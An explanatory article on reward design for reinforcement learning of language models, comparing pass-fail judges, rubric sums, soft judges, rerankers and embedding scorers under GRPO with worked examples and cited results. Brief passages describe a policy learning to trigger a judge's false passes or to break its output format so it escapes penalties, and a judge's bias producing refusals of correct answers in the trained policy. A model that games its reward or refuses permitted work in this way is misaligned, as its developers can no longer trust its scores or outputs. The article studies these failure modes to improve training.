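# Reward signals for reinforcement learning of language models: pass-fail judges, reranker scores and token-probability judges

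## How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model, called the policy, produces an output, a scorer assigns it a number called the reward, and a weight update makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models late in training, once the models can write fluent text and follow instructions.

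For mathematics and programming, the scorer can be an ordinary program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the generated code against tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the basis of most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Many of the tasks people give language models can't be scored by such a program, so a second model has to supply the reward. Developers must then decide whether to use a pass-fail verdict, a continuous score or a probability from that model.

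### The training loop

A widely used algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. One step of it runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy. These form a response group. Sampling is random, so the responses differ.
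3. Score every response.
4. Within each group, turn the rewards into advantages. An advantage is how far a response's reward lies above or below a baseline, here the group's average.
5. Change the policy's weights so that responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so, each in proportion to its advantage.

The next step starts from the updated policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses per question in its experiments, and many later experiments use groups of eight or four. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

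Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the reward a response should earn. This network is often as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so if a long answer contains one false sentence, training makes that sentence more or less likely along with the rest of the answer.

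### Why some tasks need a model as the scorer

Even with an answer key, programs that compare text often reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common mathematics checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers. Rule-based checkers like these can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers. Some of these errors are easy to fix. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave four checkers rewrites of the reference answer with exactly the same meaning. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and stray spaces and full stops caused many of the rejections.

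Free-form answers are harder to score, because no list of rules covers every way to phrase a correct sentence about law or medicine. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on college examination questions with the answer options removed. When the reward came from exact matching, accuracy on the test questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% as the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. When it came from a trained scoring model instead, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

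Other tasks, such as writing a summary or a story, have many good responses and no single right answer to match. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that a response to such a task can also succeed in one respect and fail in another. Training on questions with checkable answers does not solve this problem. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), policies rewarded only for a correct final answer stayed weak at open-ended requests, and a comparison model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions was no better. Improving on open-ended requests required a reward model. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) lists three drawbacks of using one: it brings its own biases, its competence limits the policy's, and it has to run on every sampled response.

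### From rewards to advantages

For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO computes the advantage of response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update pushes hardest towards the fourth response and leaves the third alone. If all four rewards were equal, every numerator would be zero and the group would teach nothing.

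Two older algorithms use the same loop with a different baseline, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for both. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline that need not come from the group, such as the average of all rewards so far in training. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO's advantage therefore equals GRPO's numerator times G/(G−1), which is 4/3 for a group of four.

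### What shifting and scaling leave unchanged

Replacing every reward r in a group by ar + b, where a is positive, leaves the advantages unchanged. The mean becomes a times the old mean plus b, and the standard deviation becomes a times the old one. Subtracting the mean therefore cancels b, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a. *MO-GRPO* (2025) contains this proof. In the example above, multiplying the rewards by 0.1 and adding 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1, and the advantages are still −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, tested this on real response groups and found that the resulting policy updates differed only by numerical error.

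So it does not matter whether a scorer is harsh or lenient on a given prompt, or whether its scale runs from 0 to 1 or from −10 to 10. Only the order of the responses and their relative spacing affect the policy. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from what makes a reward useful and arrives at much the same two requirements, that better responses rank higher and that the gaps between rewards reflect the gaps in quality.

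Advantages depend on the spacing of the rewards as well as their order. If the top reward in the example drops from 6 to 4, the order stays the same, but the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The third response is now encouraged instead of neutral, although its own reward hasn't changed. The *SetGRPO* experiments show the same effect with a real grader. Scoring the same responses twice shifted the advantages of whole groups together, because all the advantages in a group depend on the same mean and standard deviation.

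Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the absolute size of the differences. *ViRA* (2026) proves that the squared advantages average exactly 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal, so a group whose rewards differ only slightly pushes the policy about as hard as a group with right and wrong answers. If eleven of twelve responses have equal rewards and the twelfth has a lower one, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32 however small the gap, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets −1.

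Rewards of 0 and 1 limit how much GRPO can amplify small differences in reward when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight responses with both passes and failures, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 (a single pass or a single failure) and 0.5 (four of each), so the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. Li and colleagues trained a recommender on Reddit threads, and one of the rewards they tried was the share of people in a thread who had named the recommended title. If only one response in a group earns a reward, GRPO gives it the same advantage whether one person in 40 named its title or all 40 did. One run with this reward diverged. Another, with a control on response length,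 trained normally, and Li and colleagues regard the amplification as a worst case.

GRPO's invariance to the scale of rewards fails when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. Most implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (0.0001 in the recommender experiments), so once the spread of rewards shrinks to about that size, the advantages fade towards zero. RLOO is not invariant to scale. Adding a constant to every reward in a group still has no effect, but doubling the rewards doubles that group's influence on the policy relative to the others. A scorer that gives a narrow range of scores on some prompts therefore reduces those prompts' influence under RLOO, while GRPO scales the differences back up, including the noise.

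### Three signals

A pass-fail judge is a language model that takes the prompt, the response and usually a reference answer (a trusted answer supplied with the prompt), and outputs a verdict that becomes a reward of 1 or 0. In the version Su and colleagues built, the judge receives the last line of the response, where the policy states its conclusion, instead of the full response, and outputs a single digit. The reward doesn't reflect degrees of correctness or how close the judge came to the opposite verdict, so many responses in a group get the same reward.

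A reranker is a model that scores how well a text matches a query, and search engines use rerankers to reorder their results. When a reranker supplies the reward, the query is the question or the reference answer, the text is the response, and the output is a number on a continuous scale. Reward models trained on pairs of responses that people have ranked also take in text and output one number. Neither kind of model gives reasons or marks a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. As a result, when every response in a GRPO group is wrong, a continuous score still gives the highest-scoring one a positive advantage, whereas a pass-fail judge that correctly fails them all produces no update.

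A soft judge takes the same input as a pass-fail judge and can be the same model. Its reward is the probability of the passing verdict, calculated as the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "0" and "1". Two passing responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 would get the same reward from a pass-fail judge but different rewards from a soft judge. The calculation discards the verdict itself and any probability the model placed on other words. The reward also reflects the judge's confidence as well as the response's quality, a weakness that Wang and colleagues stress.

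Some rerankers calculate their scores the same way a soft judge does. Qwen3-Reranker, a family of rerankers from the Chinese company Alibaba, is prompted to judge whether a document meets the requirements of a query and to answer only "yes" or "no". Its score comes from comparing the likelihoods of those two words as the next token (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025). *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) presents a newer model for images and video that works the same way. But the Qwen team fine-tuned the reranker to answer "yes" for relevant documents and "no" for irrelevant ones, so a high score means relevance, and a false answer can still be relevant to the question. A pass from a soft judge means whatever its prompt defines as a pass, provided the model can follow that prompt.

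### One question and four answers

Consider the question "How many moons do Mercury and Venus have?" with the reference answer "Mercury and Venus each have zero moons." A response group of four might look like this:

| Name | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | Mercury and Venus both have zero moons. | Correct |
| Paraphrase | No natural satellite circles either of the planets closest to the Sun. | Correct |
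| Altered copy | Mercury and Venus each have two moons. | Wrong |
| Partial answer | Mercury has none, but I am not sure about Venus. | Partly right |

The near-copy and the altered copy each differ from the reference by one word, so counting shared words gives both the same score. The paraphrase is correct but shares no words with the reference. A program that required an exact match would reject all four responses, and one that searched for the word "zero" would accept only the near-copy.

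A careful reader would rank the near-copy and the paraphrase equally at the top, the partial answer below them and the altered copy last. That ranking doesn't determine whether training makes the partial answer more or less likely. If a scorer gives both correct responses its maximum score and the altered copy its minimum, the partial answer gets a positive advantage only if its reward is more than two thirds of the way up the range. Below that point, the update makes the partial answer less likely.

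## Building a pass-fail judge and measuring what it discards

A short program turns a pass-fail judge's verdict into a reward. If z is the verdict on response y to prompt x, then

r(x, y) = 1 if z = pass, and r(x, y) = 0 if z = fail.

The quality of z depends on the judge's prompt, whether the judge has access to a reference answer, its decoding method, and how the program parses its output.

### Getting a verdict

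The prompt contains the question, the response, a definition of a pass and an output format. Much of it covers unclear cases. The default prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks a response against one criterion at a time. To pass, a response must meet every part of the criterion, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". Some criteria describe faults, and for these the judge reports whether the fault is present, not whether the response is good. For the question about moons, the prompt would have to specify whether a response that covers Mercury but not Venus can pass.

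Small mismatches in wording can make a judge stricter than its designers meant. The judge prompt in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) presents each criterion as the "correct answer" and asks for a "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity. A criterion such as "mentions calling emergency services" is not an answer, so a judge that applies the prompt literally could fail a response that satisfies the criterion.

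Giving a judge a reference answer usually helps, provided the reference is correct. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), pairs of judges agreed with each other 81.4% of the time when given a reference and 76.6% without one, and weaker judges gained most in accuracy. In *ExpRL* (2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters had an error rate on mathematics of 17.8% with a correct reference, 39.2% with none and 50.4% with a wrong one. On coding problems the reference made little difference, apparently because the judge could tell from the code itself whether it solved the problem.

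Without a reference answer, a judge tends to pass whatever sounds plausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) cut the rate of false passes from 71.9% to 1.2% by making the judge commit to its own answer before scoring the response. This can only work on questions the judge can answer. On other questions, the judge would fail correct responses because they disagree with its answer.

The next choice is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it always picks the most probable one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which repeated calls gave different verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. The remaining flips probably come from rounding and batching on the provider's servers. Such flips matter in training. If all eight responses in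 a group are correct and the judge fails one by chance, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, one judge gave the same decision in all three runs on 99.0% of criteria but agreed with human labels on only 75.62%. The usual alternative to greedy decoding is to sample several verdicts and take the majority, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority verdict of three runs beat a single run and that greedy decoding lowered accuracy, while voting in *LifeSearch* added at most 0.42 percentage points. Voting removes only errors that change from run to run, and a judge that is 99% consistent makes few of those.

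The program then has to find the verdict in the text. When *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) asked two judges for plain-text verdicts, about 24% of one judge's outputs could not be parsed, compared with almost none of the other's. The paper recommends forcing the output into a fixed schema. *JudgeSense* (2026) distinguishes between verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs, and never assigns a malformed output the nearest label.

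In training, though, every response needs a reward, so the program needs a rule for judge failures. Ahmadi and colleagues retry up to three times and then record the criterion as not met. This can wrongly lower the reward when the criterion describes a desirable quality, and wrongly raise it when the criterion describes a fault, because "not met" then means no penalty. Dropping the response from its group avoids both errors, but a response that reliably makes the judge break its output format then never gets a negative advantage.

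### What one verdict leaves out

Suppose the judge has the reference answer about the moons, and its prompt requires an answer for both planets. It passes the near-copy and the paraphrase and fails the altered copy and the partial answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The paraphrase gets full credit although it shares no words with the reference. But the update penalizes the partial answer as much as the altered copy, even though only the altered copy contains a false claim.

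If k of G responses pass, each passing response gets an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each failing response gets −√(k/(G−k)), so for a given group size the advantages depend only on the number of passes.

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models a pass-fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. If a policy's wrong answers improve from hopeless to nearly right without crossing the cutoff, the verdicts stay the same. Cole recommends at least three grades, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. In tests on mathematics and science answers with seven criteria, stretching the hidden scores for one criterion away from the cutoff by half changed no pass-fail verdict. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 responses detected each of the 14 stretches at least 96.5% of the time. The test used both score distributions, which a developer would not know in advance, and Cole's model of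 the scores did not fit medical conversations. The result also doesn't show whether three grades train a better policy.

A single verdict also does not show which part of a response earned it. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the verdict back through the judge's network and divides the reward among the response's tokens according to how much each one influenced the verdict. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, this raised the score on research questions from 65.9 to 68.9.

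### How often a group teaches nothing

Suppose each response to a prompt passes independently with probability p. All G responses pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G, so the chance of a uniform group is

P(uniform) = p^G + (1−p)^G.

*Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the same formula. For the group sizes in common use it yields:

| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
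| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.526 |

With eight responses per group, more than half of the groups contain all passes or all failures once the pass rate falls below about 8% or rises above about 92%. A pass-fail reward therefore gives the least training signal on prompts the policy almost always fails or almost always passes. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run in which 85% of groups produced no update at the worst point.

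The average pass rate over a training set can hide this. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.95 and half a rate of 0.05, the average is 0.5. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.5, fewer than one group in a hundred would be uniform, but with this split 66% are. Some training methods drop uniform groups from the batch, but only after using computation to generate and judge them.

Groups that contain both passes and fails also differ in how much they change the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when k of a prompt's G responses pass, the GRPO update for that prompt equals the average direction that favours passes over fails, multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. For eight responses, that factor is 0.5 when four pass and 0.33 when only one passes.

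The tie rate is a finer measure of lost information. For one group, it is the fraction of response pairs with equal rewards, and the rate for a training run is the average over its groups. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8 and the other two with 0.6 and 0. The group is not uniform, but 15 of its 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%. With rewards of only 0 and 1, a group of eight has a tie rate of at least 12/28, or about 43%, because even an equal split leaves six tied pairs on each side.

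### Adding verdicts up

A rubric produces a graded reward from a judge that only answers yes or no. The judge gives a verdict z_k on each of K criteria with weights w_k, and the reward is

r = Σ w_k · [z_k = True] / Σ max(w_k, 0),

where the bracket equals 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights and do not count in the denominator.

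The moons question could have two criteria of weight 1, "states that Mercury has no moons" and "states that Venus has no moons". The two correct responses earn 1, the partial answer 0.5 and the altered copy 0. Their advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so training now discourages the altered copy five times as strongly as the partial answer. Adding a third criterion, "gives a false number of moons", with a weight of −1 lowers the altered copy's reward to −0.5, which raises the partial answer's advantage to zero.

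*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sum directly as the GRPO reward, with importance weights of 1 to 3 and one judge call per criterion. A language model writes the criteria in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and a teacher, because a single author tends to overlook some aspects of quality.

Ties become rarer but do not disappear. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, True/False verdicts on rubrics left tie rates of 26% to 38%, and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. The judge evaluated each criterion in a separate call, and putting all criteria into one call generally produced more ties.

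Requiring a response to meet every criterion brings the problem back. Ahmadi and colleagues trained a policy for 1,000 steps with six responses per step, then applied eight reward formulas to the judge's verdicts on all 6,000 responses. Their pass-fail formula rewarded only responses that met every positive criterion and showed none of the listed faults. Only 21 responses qualified, and the other 99.65% got zero, including some that had earned 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 of the available rubric score. Since 21 responses can belong to at most 21 groups, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have been uniform, with every response getting zero. The formulas that gave proportional partial credit gave a reward above zero to 62.2% of responses.

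The ablation shows how rare the reward would have been, but Ahmadi and colleagues did not train a policy on it, so we don't know how such a policy would have performed. The strict judge prompt may also have made passes rarer than necessary. An all-or-nothing rule can reject good responses even when the judge is fairly accurate. If the judge recognises each satisfied criterion 95% of the time, independently, a response that satisfies all ten criteria of a rubric passes only about 60% of the time.

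Training on two of the partial-credit formulas raised accuracy on heart-related test questions from 0.362 to 0.498 and 0.502. Partial credit alone does not explain those gains, since a plain weighted sum of verdicts reached only 0.396, which was not significantly above the starting point. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a bonus for prompts with long rubrics, but GRPO's scaling cancels that bonus. All responses to a prompt share one rubric, so the bonus multiplies every reward in the group by the same number. The formula without the bonus performed about as well. The two better policies also took longer to respond, which suggests that their answers were longer and could cover more criteria.

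### True/False against a 0–10 rating

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a finer verdict trains a better policy. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, sampling eight responses per question. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. By default, the judge wrote a short critique and then answered True or False for each rubric criterion. One variant replaced True/False with a rating from 0 to 10. Two others kept True/False, but one left out the critique and the other moved it after the verdict. GPT-OSS-120B, which took no part in training, then graded the policies on four test sets.

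The table gives mean scores over repeated runs. An asterisk marks a difference from the default that is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations.

| Policy and training judge | Test set | Default | 0–10 rating | No critique | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | HealthBench | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.153* |
| | RaR-Medicine | 0.266 | 0.255 | 0.257 | 0.275 |
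| | ResearchQA | 0.371 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.414* |
| | RaR-Science | 0.302 | 0.333* | 0.340* | 0.346* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B | HealthBench | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.160 |
| | RaR-Medicine | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.282 |
| | ResearchQA | 0.383 | 0.402 | 0.367* | 0.366* |
| | RaR-Science | 0.334 | 0.349* | 0.332 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | HealthBench | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.261 |
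| | RaR-Medicine | 0.313 | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| | ResearchQA | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.553 | 0.572* |
| | RaR-Science | 0.516 | 0.505* | 0.516 | 0.528* |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B | HealthBench | 0.261 | 0.269* | 0.262 | 0.261 |
| | RaR-Medicine | 0.321 | 0.326 | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| | ResearchQA | 0.557 | 0.589* | 0.561 | 0.571 |
| | RaR-Science | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.515 | 0.521 |

The rating scored higher than True/False in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time. Only five of the gaps exceed the reported spread, four favouring the rating and one favouring True/False. The rating scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge and three of eight with the weaker one. Seven of eight is less likely to happen by chance, but the comparisons are not fully independent because each policy was evaluated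 on two test sets.

The ratings were not consistently more accurate. Switching to ratings lowered agreement with a panel of three stronger models in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B, but raised it in three of four with Qwen2.5-3B. Ratings were more stable over repeated calls in seven of eight settings, but the measure favours them, since a rating that moves from 7 to 8 loses a tenth of a point and a flipped True/False verdict loses a whole point. Ratings did reliably separate responses, lowering the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. Zhang and colleagues offer this as the reason for the better policies.

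The printed rating prompt lists the score before the explanation, whereas the default prompt asks for the explanation first, so some of the rating's effect could come from the order. But order made little difference with the stronger judge, where the rating did best.

### Critique before or after the verdict

Asking for the verdict first scored highest or tied for highest among the three True/False versions in 12 of 16 comparisons. It beat the default by more than the spread five times, always with the weaker judge. The default beat it by more than the spread once, with the stronger judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. Leaving out the critique had no consistent effect.

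Verdict-first judging was the most accurate version in five of eight settings. It also made the judge more lenient than the default, correctly identifying more of the satisfied criteria but fewer of the unsatisfied ones.

These results weaken the explanation based on ties. With the weaker judge, asking for the verdict first raised the tie rate in all four settings, from 38.0% to 45.5% in one, yet the policies still improved. In another setting, leaving out the critique raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4% and made 38.8% of groups uniform, but the policy scored the same as the default within the spread. Although the tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run, a reward with fewer ties clearly doesn't guarantee a better policy.

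In a smaller check with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, both the rating and the verdict-first order beat the default on three of four test sets. On the fourth, RaR-Medicine, the default scored 0.533, the rating 0.523 and the verdict-first order 0.498. These scores are the best from each run, with no measure of spread.

### False passes and false fails

One wrong verdict changes the advantages of the whole group. If the judge wrongly fails the paraphrase about the moons, the near-copy's advantage rises from +1 to +1.73 and the other three responses get −0.58, so training favours the reference's wording. If the judge instead wrongly passes the altered copy, that false answer gets +0.58, the same as the two correct ones. The partial answer, which was the only response to admit uncertainty, falls to −1.73 and is the only one penalised.

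Over many groups the effect has a simple form. Let J be the share of correct responses the judge passes minus the share of wrong responses it passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that

E[A | correct] − E[A | wrong] = J / σ,

where A is the advantage and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average reward of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by exactly J, and GRPO divides that difference by σ. If half the responses are correct, a perfect judge produces a gap of 2. A judge that passes 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7 and a gap of 1.41. If 24% of its outputs also fail to parse and count as fails, the gap shrinks to 1.08.

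When J is positive, training makes correct responses more likely. When J is zero the policy drifts, and when J is negative incorrect responses become more likely. Rad and colleagues confirmed that the direction changes at zero by adding random errors to the checks on a coding task. Their theory also predicts that, as long as J is positive, its size affects how fast the policy learns but not its final accuracy. Results with real judges fit this theory less well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, and judges with at least 92% improved it.

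False passes and false fails can do different amounts of harm even when they occur at the same rate. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added random errors to a checker and measured the average score on six benchmarks. Wrongly failing 10% of correct answers lowered the score from 48.4 to 47.8, while wrongly passing 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests why. When only one response in ten is correct, a false-pass rate of 10% makes nearly half of all passes wrong. The advantage gap is then 2.3, compared with 3.1 for the same rate of false fails. When nine in ten responses are correct, the two gaps swap and false fails do more harm.

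This matters because judges often err towards passing. Gupta and Joshi list one language-model judge that passed 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.5. Consistent errors are worse than random ones because a policy can learn to trigger false passes. Consistent false fails also shape the policy. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a judge's bias against one class of correct answers led to outright refusals in the trained policy, and that using a jury of judges with the same bias did not prevent this.

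### When pass-fail is the better choice

A pass has a clear meaning, so people can label a sample of responses using the definition in the prompt and count the judge's false passes and false fails. Deciding whether a 7 out of 10 should have been a 6 is much harder. Pass-fail rewards also have a fixed scale, which limits how far GRPO can magnify small differences in reward.

For some tasks, a near miss should get no reward. An answer that gets a medication dose wrong by a factor of ten should fail even if the rest is excellent, and partial credit may teach the policy to write good prose around wrong doses. A weak judge may also be able to give only coarse verdicts reliably. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, True/False did better than the rating in five of eight comparisons, though only one of those gaps was clear.

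*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, generally recommends continuous rewards, and binary ones only when the task is truly pass-fail and the model already succeeds sometimes. The moons question meets the first condition if a partial answer is of no use to the person asking. Whether it meets the second depends on the policy's pass rate.

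## Using a reranker or other learned scorer as the reward

A pass-fail judge leaves many responses in a group tied because it can give only two rewards. A learned scorer returns a fractional score, so exact ties are rare. The meaning of a high score depends on the scorer's training examples, and most rerankers were trained on examples of relevance, not correctness.

### How a reranker scores two texts

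Most rerankers are cross-encoders, which process the query and the document together as one sequence. The network's attention layers relate words in the query directly to words in the document, and the network then outputs a single number.

There are two common ways to get that number. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) removes the final layer of a small language model, which normally gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and replaces it with a new layer that outputs a single score. Qwen3-Reranker keeps the original layer and uses two of its outputs. If ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the raw scores, or logits, of the words "yes" and "no", the reranker's score for query q and document d is

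r(q, d) = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no)).

The score is the probability of "yes" when only "yes" and "no" are considered. It equals σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, so it depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The calculation involves no text generation or random sampling.

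The training labels are usually binary, as with Qwen3-Reranker. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026) also starts with binary labels, then uses a teacher model's scores to train finer preferences among the documents for each query. The data come from search and question-answering collections. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* uses four such collections, including Fever, a set of factual claims with passages that support or refute them.

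### Why relevance differs from correctness

For a search engine, a passage that refutes a claim is as relevant as one that supports it. A web page that wrongly states that Mercury and Venus each have two moons is highly relevant to someone asking how many moons they have. The irrelevant passages in a training set are mostly about other topics, so a reranker gets little training on passages that address the question but answer it wrongly.

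*Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that relevant documents often lack what a language model needs to answer precisely. It therefore retrains the reranker using a language model's answers. The reranker selects documents, the language model answers from them, and the reranker's reward is the answer's score against the known correct answer. This teaches the reranker to find useful documents, but not to grade answers.

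### Embedding similarity and preference models

An embedding model converts each text into a vector separately. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The model can calculate the vector for a reference answer once and reuse it for every response. But it processes the reference and the response separately, so a difference of one decisive word affects the score only if it changes the vectors, each of which summarises a whole text.

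A preference reward model takes a prompt and a response, usually without a reference answer. Its training data are pairs of responses in which people, or another model, preferred one to the other. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard Bradley-Terry loss for such a model:

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))],

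where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss rises to 2.13.

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change this loss, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

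A scorer's architecture has little to do with what its score means. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* builds its rerankers and preference models the same way, by adding a new scoring layer to a language model. The rerankers measure relevance and the preference models measure preference because they are trained on different data.

### What to pair with the response

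To use a reranker as a reward, a developer gives it the response as the document and another text, such as the question or the reference answer, as the query. If the query is the question, the score indicates whether the response addresses it. If the query is the reference answer, the score indicates whether the two answers concern the same thing, although a pair of answers looks unlike the queries and passages in the reranker's training data.

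The source document is a natural text to score a summary against, since a summary should contain only what the source supports. But a relevance score does not test support, because a summary can stay on topic and still reverse a finding. A natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another, comes closer to testing it. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) uses one to compare responses with reference answers, and combines the result with embedding similarity and the overlap in named entities. It then sets the reward to +1 if the combined score is above a threshold and −1 if it is below. GRPO treats these values the same as 1 and 0, so the threshold brings back the ties of a pass-fail judge.

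The table shows scores from three scorers for the question about moons, with the advantages in brackets. The scores are invented, but they follow from what each scorer learns to measure.

| Response | Reranker, paired with the question | Embedding similarity to the reference | Scorer trained on graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.98 (+0.92) | 0.97 (+1.16) | 0.95 (+1.11) |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 (−0.24) | 0.72 (−1.26) | 0.85 (+0.80) |
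| Altered copy | 0.97 (+0.86) | 0.93 (+0.78) | 0.15 (−1.34) |
| Partial answer | 0.60 (−1.54) | 0.78 (−0.68) | 0.40 (−0.57) |

The reranker and the embedding model both reward the altered copy, which is false, and discourage the correct paraphrase. A pass-fail judge with the reference answer would do the opposite. The reranker also penalizes the partial answer most, because an admission of ignorance is less relevant to the question than a confident false answer. A scorer trained on graded answers can avoid these errors if its training data include fluent answers with wrong facts.

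### Logits, probabilities and ranks

A reranker's logit gap and its probability always rank responses in the same order but space them differently, because the sigmoid squeezes differences near 0 and 1. The step from 0.60 to 0.80 is 20 times as large as the step from 0.97 to 0.98 in probability, but only 2.4 times as large in logits. If the reward in the first column were the logit gap, the advantages would be +1.11, −0.63, +0.82 and −1.31, and the penalty on the paraphrase would more than double.

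Logits preserve distinctions among responses that all score well, but one extreme value can dominate the group. Probabilities limit extreme values, but when every response scores above 0.99, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. Liang and colleagues apply a sigmoid to their preference model's scores to bring them between 0 and 1.

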